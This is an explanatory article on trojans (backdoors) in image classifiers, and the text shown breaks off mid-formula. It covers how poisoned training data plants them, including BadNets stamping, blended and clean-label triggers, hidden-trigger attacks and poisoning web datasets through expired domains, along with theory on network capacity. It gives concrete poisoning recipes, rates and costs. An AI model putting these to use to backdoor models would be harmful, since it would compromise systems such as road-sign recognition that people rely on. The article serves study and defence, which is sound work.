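# Trojans in image classifiers: how poisoned data implants them, how they are detected, and how pruning removes them

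## What is a trojan in an image classifier, and who could plant one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It might label a road sign as "stop" or "speed limit", or a handwritten digit as one of ten numerals. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that makes the classifier give an answer an attacker chose in advance when a secret pattern appears in the picture. The classifier works normally on ordinary pictures.

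### How a classifier works

Modern image classifiers are almost all neural networks. The network takes the picture's pixel values as a long list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced trojans in image classifiers, write the step from one layer to the next as

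aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i, wᵢ and bᵢ are that layer's weights and biases, and φ is a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron multiplies the activations from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, adds a bias and applies φ. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

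Much of the research on trojans uses convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. The neurons are grouped into channels, and all the neurons in a channel apply the same weights, each at a different position. A channel therefore responds to one kind of feature, such as an edge or a blob of red, wherever it occurs in the picture. When researchers describe removing "a neuron" from such a layer, they usually mean the whole channel.

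A training algorithm sets the network's weights using a large set of images, each with a label that should name what it shows. It changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. The loss is calculated from the labels whether or not they are correct, so training on a stop sign labelled "speed limit" pushes the network towards that wrong answer. After training, the developer measures the network's accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training.

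### The trigger, the target label and the test that misses them

Suppose a car uses a classifier to recognise road signs, and an attacker has made the classifier label any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues built such a classifier, and point out that the error could cause an autonomous car to drive through a junction without stopping. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label.

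Two numbers measure how well such an attack works, and the attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target label. Triggered images of real speed-limit signs are excluded because "speed limit" is the correct label for them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of speed-limit signs, and the classifier gets 960 right. Its clean accuracy is 96%. If the attacker then adds the sticker to the 950 photographs of other things and the model labels 931 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 98%.

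Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out images reaches some threshold, so the attacker's model must also reach it. The attacker does not need to see the user's test images, because a good trojaned model does well on ordinary images in general. A bigger test set helps little, because it gives a more precise estimate of clean accuracy but still contains no triggers. If one photograph did happen to include a yellow sticker, the tester would see one more mistake among forty.

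Gu and colleagues offer an intuition for how one network can hold both behaviours. Imagine two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that only detects the sticker, with a final layer that overrides the first whenever the second detects the sticker. An attacker who must keep to the user's network design cannot add the second network, but can look for weights that make the one network do both jobs.

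### Two things that resemble a trojan

A sticker on a stop sign can also fool a classifier that has no trojan. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack with black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers caused the error the attackers wanted in 100% of images taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that stickers of this sort made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the same error as in the running example. Such images are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed to make a model misclassify them, without tampering with the model itself.

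To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a pattern that happens to fool a finished model, so the model's weaknesses largely determine what the pattern looks like. To plant a trojan, the attacker first picks a pattern, which can be as innocuous as a sticky note, and then gets the model to respond to it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in their survey *Backdoor Learning* that finding an adversarial example usually takes many queries to the model, whereas someone who knows a trojan's trigger can use it at once.

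Trojans are hardest to distinguish from universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that change a clean model's answer on many different images. Li and colleagues grant that the two can seem to be the same thing. They differ in whether someone trained the response into the model, and a person who has only the finished model has no record of its training.

Trojans are also closely related to poisoning, which means tampering with training data. Poisoning is the most common way to plant a trojan, but some poisoning only lowers accuracy, which a test on held-out data would reveal. For example, Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a shared training scheme in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular picture chosen in advance. Like a trojan, it doesn't reduce accuracy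 on clean pictures, but it has no trigger, so an attacker cannot use it on new pictures by adding a sticker.

### Three attackers

Li and colleagues sort attacks by what the victim took from someone else: a dataset, a training service or a finished model.

An attacker who controls only training images has the least power. The victim chooses the network, runs the training and deploys the result. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the attacker posts a poisoned dataset on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and somebody trains on it. An attacker who owns a few websites has much less control and can swap only a few pictures in a collection of millions, without editing the labels.

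A malicious training service controls the whole training run. The user sends a network design and a dataset, and receives trained weights. The service can add poisoned images, change the settings of the training algorithm or write some of the weights directly. It cannot change the design, because the user would notice. The user still has the original dataset, but inspecting it won't reveal the poisoned images, which were only ever on the service's machines.

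The third attacker offers a finished model for download and controls everything up to that point, including the network's design, but needs people to download it. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found one way to get those downloads through Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. When an author deletes an account there, anyone can register the old name and upload a malicious model under it, and other people's software may still rely on that name, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that by November 2026 AI agents could plant trojans in vision-language models, which answer in text about images, by editing the weights without any training.

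Each of these attackers can do everything a weaker one can. All three can use an attack that needs only poisoned images, but someone who can only tamper with a dataset can't use one that needs a special loss function. A high attack success rate therefore means little unless we know how much control the attacker had.

### What the defender holds

Defenders differ just as much in what they can do. Someone who trains a model on downloaded images has the training data and can do almost anything, including throwing out suspicious images, changing the training procedure, and examining the trained model.

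Someone who downloads a model, or pays a service to train one, typically has the finished network and a small set of trusted clean images. This defender can run images through the network, read every activation, search for triggers, and edit or retrain the weights, but cannot see the poisoned images used to plant the trojan. The defender can use the clean images to check whether a repair has reduced ordinary accuracy and to learn what normal activations look like.

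The defender in the weakest position has only query access, usually through a company's online interface, and can just send pictures and read the answers. According to Li and colleagues, some methods try to reconstruct a trigger even from this. The defender can also alter or reject suspicious pictures before sending them, but cannot repair the model.

Most research addresses the middle case. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods work on a model after training, 33% intervene during training, and fewer than 5% clean the data beforehand or combine stages. They think this emphasis neglects the earlier stages, where defence is more effective. That criticism is fair for anyone who trains their own models, but many organisations do not. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the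 final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, says the programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often have little or no view of the training data.

### Can outsiders tamper with public image datasets?

Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that an attacker could get bad images into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain can serve any picture they like from the old address, and the dataset's list will still point to it.

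By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had already lapsed. Older datasets were more vulnerable. In FaceScrub, a set of about 100,000 celebrity faces labelled by name, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of the images for $1,000.

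Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone still downloads these lists. They bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every request with a "not found" error, and logged who made it. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys expired domains can replace the images hosted there but cannot rewrite their captions, so the attacker has to choose domains whose captions are already useful. If the list says "speed limit sign" beside an address that is for sale, the attacker can buy it and put a different picture there, which creates a mislabelled training example. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M, using a model that learns to match images to captions and can then serve as a classifier. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed the model's answer on a chosen picture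 in 60% of attempts. The same number of replacements made an image-safety filter label a chosen picture "not safe for work" more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were targeted poisoning with no trigger, so they show that bought domains can steer a model, but not how well this method would plant a trojan. It would probably work, since the paper cites earlier evidence that some kinds of attack, including trojans, succeeded at poisoning rates as low as 0.001%.

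Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed both their owners and their images. They found one in CC-3M, a smaller captioned dataset for which they had the original images, but it belonged to a domain reseller serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was much weaker because about 183 million images had changed since the dataset's release and the team could examine only a sample of a few thousand domains.

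Maintainers can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does, so that downloaders can reject altered images. Six of the datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three large datasets released later did not. The checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In LAION-400M, a strict check would have thrown out those 183 million images, nearly half the collection. Hashes also protect only people who check them. FaceScrub already had hashes, but nearly all the third-party tools for downloading it ignored them.

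Downloading training images from published lists of web addresses, the practice that makes the attack possible, was still common in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) records a download of DataComp, another web-scale collection, under way in April of that year. About 283 million images, 76.1% of those requested, remained after the download stage. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs, from its published list of addresses. Its downloader guards against broken files and error pages, but these checks don't confirm that a picture is the one the annotators saw. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) instead stores the images itself, partly because other people can change the content at a web link, but it can do so only because the pictures are in the public domain.

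Recent work on planted web content mostly concerns text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public comment sections are a feasible way into the training data of language models, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence of state-adjacent propaganda in such data. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers for trojans are not currently turning up in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack. That is only limited evidence, because detectors can miss trojans, especially those designed to evade them.

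## How does poisoned training data implant a trojan?

The simplest way to plant a trojan through training data is dirty-label poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the images and labels them as something they do not show. Training on these images produces the trojan without any change to the training algorithm. An attacker can also leave every label correct, but such clean-label attacks tend to be weaker. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports tests in which two of them succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time after poisoning a tenth of the target class.

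### Stamping and relabelling

Gu and colleagues first choose a trigger and a target label. They pick a fraction of the training images at random, stamp the trigger on a copy of each one, and give the copies the target label. They keep the originals in the training set with their correct labels, so the set contains each chosen picture twice, with two different labels, and the trigger is the only difference between the two images. Then they train the network as usual.

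Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, give a general formula for stamping, which in slightly simpler notation is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Here x is the original picture, d is the trigger pattern and m is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the trigger's pixel replaces it where m is 1. Values in between mix the two, so a mask of 0.2 makes the pattern look like a faint watermark. For a yellow sticker on a stop sign, m is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else.

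The training algorithm then minimises the average loss over the whole training set:

L = (1/N) · [ Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) over poisoned images ]

N is the number of training images, f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, y is the correct label, t is the target label and ℓ is the loss on a single image. A common choice for ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label. The formula separates the two groups only for clarity, since the algorithm treats all the labels alike.

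### Why training picks up the trigger

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. To poison 1% of the training images, an attacker could take 500 from the nine classes other than "aeroplane", put a white square in the corner of each and relabel them "aeroplane". The training set would then have 5,500 images labelled "aeroplane", and one in eleven of them would show something else, such as a frog or a truck, with a white square in the corner.

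Now suppose that, partway through training, the network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on a typical clean image, a loss of about 0.05. It has not yet learned the trigger, so it gives "aeroplane" a probability of only 1% on a frog with a white square, a loss of about 4.6. The 500 poisoned images are 1% of the data but account for nearly half of the total loss, so training strongly favours changes to the network that make it label them "aeroplane".

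The 500 poisoned pictures all contain a white square that no clean image has. The network doesn't need to memorise each picture, because a change to the weights that raises the score for "aeroplane" whenever the square appears will lower the loss on all 500 at once, without raising the loss on clean images. Every image with the trigger carries the target label, so the trigger predicts that label perfectly. Few natural features are as reliable. Wings, for example, appear on birds as well as aeroplanes. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial.

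Poisoning 1% of the training data can be enough to implant a trojan. The attack in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) succeeded more than 90% of the time at about that rate.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so no clean digit could set off the trojan.

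They first trained networks to classify one chosen digit as another when the single-pixel trigger was present, and tried all 90 possible pairs. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. The networks failed to give triggered digits the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, with the highest failure rate in the attack that turned 1s into 5s.

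In the "all-to-all" variant, the trigger makes the network read each digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. This is harder because the network still has to recognise the digit before it can give the next one. It missed the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images, only slightly more than the 0.50% of ordinary digits misread by a network trained on clean data. In some runs, the network fit the poisoned data only after the team adjusted training settings such as the step size, which an attacker who controls only the dataset can't do.

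The road-sign experiments used a US dataset of 8,612 photographs, with stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs as the three classes. The network had to find and classify each sign in a photograph. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The dataset records where each sign is, so the team could paste the trigger onto it at the right scale.

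| Model | Clean accuracy, average over classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three trojans worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Average clean accuracy barely changed with the yellow square and the flower, but fell by almost three points with the bomb. The change was larger in the target class. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell in all three models, by 12 points with the bomb, and a user who checked each class separately might have noticed.

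For a physical test, the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph isn't enough to estimate how often this would work, but it shows that a trigger pasted digitally into training images can also work on a real object.

People often adapt a downloaded network to a new task, so Gu and colleagues also tested whether a trojan survives this. They kept the convolutional layers of a trojaned US sign model and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of five classes of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly. A model adapted in the same way from an untrojaned US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the trojaned model and by 2.5 points in the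 other. A user who compared the two on clean images would have preferred the trojaned one.

This is weaker than the original attack. Retraining had replaced the layers that connected the trigger to a label, and the experiment measured only lost accuracy, so it doesn't show that an attacker could still choose the label.

### An attacker who can add only a few images

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only add some images. An insider on a data-collection team could do this. They tested the attack on a face-recognition system, using about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. The attacker's goal was to make the system identify anyone who showed the trigger as one particular person. They counted an attack as successful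 only if the network gave that person a probability above 85%.

In one version, the attacker blends a faint pattern k into the whole picture:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

This is the stamping formula with the same mask value, α, at every pixel. The attacker can use a low value for the training images, where a person might spot the pattern, and a higher one later, when nobody is checking. Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into 115 training images at 2% strength. The attack then succeeded on 83% of new pictures with the cartoon at 20% strength. With 577 poisoned images, it succeeded on 99.9%. Clean accuracy was about 97% in both cases, against 97.8% for a model trained without poisoned images, and fell to 95.6% with 1,154 poisoned images.

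The 115 poisoned images were only about 0.02% of the whole dataset, but they were probably a sizeable share of the images labeled with the target's name, because the dataset averaged fewer than 500 photographs per person.

Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, because it is hard for an attacker to blend a cartoon into their own face at a security gate. Pasting purple sunglasses onto 57 training photographs gave a success rate of around 90%. The attack still worked when the sunglasses were at 20% opacity in the training images and full opacity afterwards. Large black-framed glasses, also pasted onto 57 images, succeeded only 7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pair of glasses they tried succeeded more than 90% of the time.

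Real glasses gave mixed results. Five volunteers posed in a pair of sunglasses, and the team poisoned the training set with a mixture of real and edited photographs. With 40 of these photographs, the system identified two of the volunteers as the target in every test photograph. For the other three, even 200 did not bring the rate to 100%.

In the last experiment, the network's first 37 layers came from earlier training on clean faces, and only the final layer was trained on poisoned data. The Hello Kitty trigger now needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7%, but a pattern of random noise needed only 11 to reach 99.9%. The earlier layers had not been trained on that pattern, so training the final layer must have linked features that already responded to it to the target.

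### Poisoning rate, trigger and architecture

More poisoned images generally make a trojan more reliable. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of stamped digits in the training data, the network gave stamped digits the attacker's label more often but also misclassified more clean digits. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

Early papers used such different data, triggers and networks that nobody could compare their success rates directly. Truong and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison in 2020, with three network designs, four triggers and two datasets. The triggers were a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, and a "low-variance" pattern made from the directions in which ordinary images differ least. The poisoned images replaced 10% of the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this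 was about 1% of the dataset, as in the worked example above. It was about 2% of Flowers, a set of some 4,000 photographs in five classes.

Attack success rates in Truong and colleagues, averaged over all target classes:

| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
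| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |

No trigger works best on every dataset and network. With ResNet-50, the sine wave was the strongest trigger on CIFAR-10 but among the weakest on Flowers. The fixed square succeeded on Flowers more than twice as often with ResNet-50 as with NasNet-Mobile. In a separate test on NasNet, the sine wave was highly effective when poisoned images replaced 2% of the target class, or about 0.2% of CIFAR-10, whereas the randomly placed square was only moderately successful even at poisoning rates too high to be practical.

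The choice of images to stamp also affects how often the attack succeeds. With the same number of poisoned images, the sine-wave attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 97% of the time when the images came from all nine other classes and 58% when they came from one. Truong and colleagues suspect that the network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of object. The victim can also weaken the attack by changing the training loss, without knowing anything about the trigger. Adding a term that changes how the network groups images of the same class cut average attack success on Flowers from 82% to 51%.

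A stronger trigger can make up for a lower poisoning rate. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this tradeoff for a very simple two-class model. If the model can only learn weights for fixed features, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of one class, so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned images needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a new feature, the strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong.

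They checked this on artificial data with the same averages and spread as real image sets. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% poisoning and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model that learned a feature and 15% against the one that did not. A weaker trigger was also enough to attack an actual network when its features could adapt. The face-recognition results fit the theory only in part. Freezing the earlier layers made the Hello Kitty attack harder, as expected, but made the random-noise attack easier. Features from earlier training may already pick up some triggers well, which the theory doesn't account for.

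However, a stronger trigger in the training images does not always make the attack more successful. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows for another family of simple models that, if the trigger's strength at test time is fixed, success peaks at some training strength and then declines. A very obvious trigger makes the poisoned images easy to fit, so they may have less influence on the model. In an older example, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1,154 images with the random pattern and then tested it at 10% strength. The attack succeeded 45% of the time when the training images also had the pattern at 10%, and 14% of the time when they had it at 20%.

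The same theoretical paper concludes that triggers work best along directions in which the data vary little. This may not hold for pretrained deep networks, because Truong and colleagues' low-variance trigger did badly in most of their networks.

In recent tests at higher poisoning rates, simple attacks almost always worked. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Every attack succeeded between 96.7% and 100% of the time, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points on MNIST or 3.3 on Fashion-MNIST. Because success was already close to 100% at the 5% rate, the results don't show how few poisoned images an attacker needs. The tests also used logistic regression and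 two other classical methods, so they provide little evidence about how today's neural networks differ from one another.

An attacker has good reasons not to poison more training data than necessary. In one test in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a trojaned model classified 99% of a small clean set correctly when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 92% when 10% was poisoned. Higher poisoning rates also make trojans easier to detect, according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025).

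### What forms inside the network

Gu and colleagues found filters (the shared weights of a channel) in the first layer of their digit networks that seemed to recognise only the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters. The stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, and the team thinks the network may have built up its detector gradually over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons were active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise.

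Trojan neurons respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to ordinary images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports them in a face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger and in a speech-recognition network.

Gu and colleagues used the discovery to strengthen their attack on the Swedish model. Before the retraining, they multiplied the input weights of the trojan neurons by a constant. A factor of 20 cut accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, 25 points below the honest model. This is good evidence that the neurons help cause the errors. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% with a factor of 20 and 59.4% with a factor of 100. Neurons that were completely inactive on clean images should not have had that effect, so the trojan neurons probably responded to clean images too.

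Liu and colleagues attribute trojans to a network's spare capacity. They reason that a network that can learn the attacker's task without getting worse at its ordinary task must have had enough capacity for both, and they take the trojan neurons to be units that the ordinary task had left unused.

Mathematical work supports the broad claim that there must be room for both tasks. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the "memorization capacity" of a learning problem. This is roughly the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still labeling every ordinary input correctly. They show that, for two-class problems and a learner that fits its training data perfectly, a trojan is possible if the capacity, counting only the sets that the attacker's possible triggers can produce, is at least one, and impossible if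 it is zero.

For example, the corner pixels are dark in every clean MNIST image, so clean images don't constrain the weights a classifier gives those pixels. An attacker can use poisoned images to set these weights without changing how the classifier treats clean images. Khan and Abusager easily trojaned logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons, on MNIST with a white square in that corner. By contrast, Manoj and Blum give an example of a linear classifier that has a capacity of zero because its ordinary inputs cover every part of the input space.

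In their framework, the number of poisoned images an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. The learner fits every training image perfectly, so adding clean images does not stop it from fitting the poisoned ones. The poisoned share matters in Seddik and Seddik's result because their model has too few parameters to fit every image, so it trades off errors on poisoned images against errors on clean ones.

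The narrower claim that the trojan moves into idle neurons is true of only some trojans. Seddik and Seddik's model has only one neuron, and its detector for a hidden trigger has zero strength when the data are clean and grows stronger with the amount of poison. Chen and colleagues' frozen face network used features already in use from earlier training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that spread the trojan across several layers. Liu and colleagues themselves built an attack that puts the trojan and the ordinary task on the same neurons, to defeat defenders who prune the idle ones.

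## Can poisoned images be found by inspecting the training data?

Dirty-label poisoning is easy to notice by looking through downloaded images before training on them, because a frog labelled "aeroplane" is an obvious mistake even to someone who overlooks the white square in its corner. In the CIFAR-10 example above, one in eleven of the images labelled "aeroplane" shows something else, so a person who looked at 100 of them would expect to find about nine mislabelled images, all with the same square.

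People can't inspect every image in a web-scale dataset, but a program can select which ones they check. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried a simple version of this on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images. They calculated this classifier's loss on every training image, expecting it to be high on the poisoned ones because they were mislabelled. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. An inspector who saw 20 mislabelled images with the same pattern in the corner should be able to identify the trigger and search for the other 80.

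### Poisoning without wrong labels

Clean-label poisoning removes this clue because the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, such as photographs of aeroplanes, and leaves their labels unchanged. The method also suits an attacker who can't edit labels, such as someone who has bought an expired web domain.

When poisoned images are correctly labelled, the attack is harder because the network can classify them without learning the trigger. Suppose the attacker puts white squares on 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Partway through training, the network should do about as well on these as on other aeroplanes, because the wings are still visible. The 500 images then account for only 1% of the total loss, compared with nearly half when the squares were on mislabelled frogs and trucks. Learning that the square means "aeroplane" would therefore barely lower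 the loss.

Turner and colleagues found that this simple version works badly. Even when they stamped the trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. When the stamped images had wrong labels, about 75 were enough for a very effective attack.

They concluded that the poisoned images need to be hard to classify without the trigger, and tried two ways of making them so. One used a generative network, which turns short lists of numbers into realistic pictures. They found the lists that best reproduced a picture from the target class and a picture from another class, then generated a new picture from a list a small part of the way from the first to the second. The other method made adversarial examples by slightly changing the pixels of a target-class picture in whatever way most increased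 the loss of a separately trained network. In both cases they then added the trigger and kept the target-class label. They limited the changes so that, in their own judgment, every picture they inspected still matched its label.

With the adversarial method, poisoning 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the target classes. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change unless the attacker poisoned the entire target class. In that case, the network relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified every ordinary image of the class.

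The adversarial method worked better than the generative one, which the team attributes to the generated pictures being blurry. A network can fit a blurry picture by learning to use the trigger only when the image has few other clear features, which doesn't help the attacker when the trigger appears on a sharp photograph of a truck. An adversarial picture contains features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to let the trigger override them. In a test consistent with this explanation, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it fail.

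They also checked directly that the network was relying on the trigger. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was low, but the loss on the same images with the trigger removed stayed high to the end.

Developers often flip and crop training images at random, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. When the team repeated the trigger in all four corners, the flips and crops made the attack more successful. The team also made the trigger fainter to hide it from inspectors. That attack failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300 or more. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using a full-strength trigger on the trained network raised the rate to almost 100%.

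### Triggers that are easy to learn or absent from the data

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, looked for a faint trigger that a network could easily detect, instead of making the pictures harder to classify. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's network. For MNIST, they used a ramp that slightly brightens the picture from left to right, which is hard for people to see but easy for a network to detect against the digits' uniform dark background. The ramp was hard to detect in photographs of traffic signs, which have much more texture, so there they used faint sine-wave stripes. Later papers call this attack SIG.

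The attack needed many poisoned images. With the ramp on 40% of the training images of the target digit, it succeeded on 69% to 91% of images of other digits, depending on the target, and a stronger ramp at test time raised this to between 90% and 99%. With 20% poisoned, the attack succeeded on 23% to 77% at the original ramp strength, and success fell rapidly when less than 20% was poisoned. Barni and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about ten times as many poisoned images as one who also mislabels them.

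The traffic-sign results were weaker. When 20% of the target class's training images had stripes, the attack succeeded 26% to 73% of the time with the faintest stripes at test time and 78% to 93% of the time with the strongest. These figures are averages over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the attack did worse across all fifteen.

Both of these attacks leave the trigger in the training images, where someone might find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept it out of the training data. Their attack applies to a victim who downloads a pretrained network and trains only its last layers on new images. The attacker starts with a picture from the target class, say a terrier, and a picture from another class with the trigger, a small coloured patch, pasted on it. The attacker then changes the terrier picture's pixels, within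 a tight limit, until the pretrained network's activations for it resemble those for the patched picture. The result still looks like a terrier and is labelled "terrier". When the victim trains the last layers to classify this image as a terrier, the boundary between the classes shifts, and the network then classifies many patched pictures as terriers.

Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class and trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart. It classified 98.2% of clean pictures correctly. When the patch, which covered less than 2% of the image, was added to pictures from the other class, it classified only 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 98.7% for a model trained on clean data. Ordinary dirty-label poisoning with the same number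 of images had almost the same effect, reducing accuracy on patched pictures to 42.4%.

Two-class problems are easy for the attacker because there is only one wrong answer. With 20 classes, the attack gave the target label to 69% of patched pictures from one chosen class, but to only 31% when the pictures could come from any class. With 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned images, it succeeded 36% of the time on one chosen class. The attack also depends on the pretrained network's features. When it targeted an earlier layer, accuracy on patched pictures was 50% if the victim retrained only the last layer and 65% if the victim retrained three, so more retraining weakened the attack.

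### Checkerboard

Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, can now succeed with very few poisoned images, at least when the images are small. In 2024, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* described them as generally less effective than attacks with wrong labels, needing more poisoned images for a lower success rate. In May 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues published an attack in *Checkerboard* that succeeded 95.7% of the time after they poisoned 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% of the training set. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 94.6%, against 94.1% for a model trained on clean data.

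Like Barni and colleagues, they looked for a faint pattern that a network learns easily, but they derived theirs mathematically. A trigger should move images in a direction in which natural images rarely differ, so that the shift stands out from ordinary variation. They measure this as

separation = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

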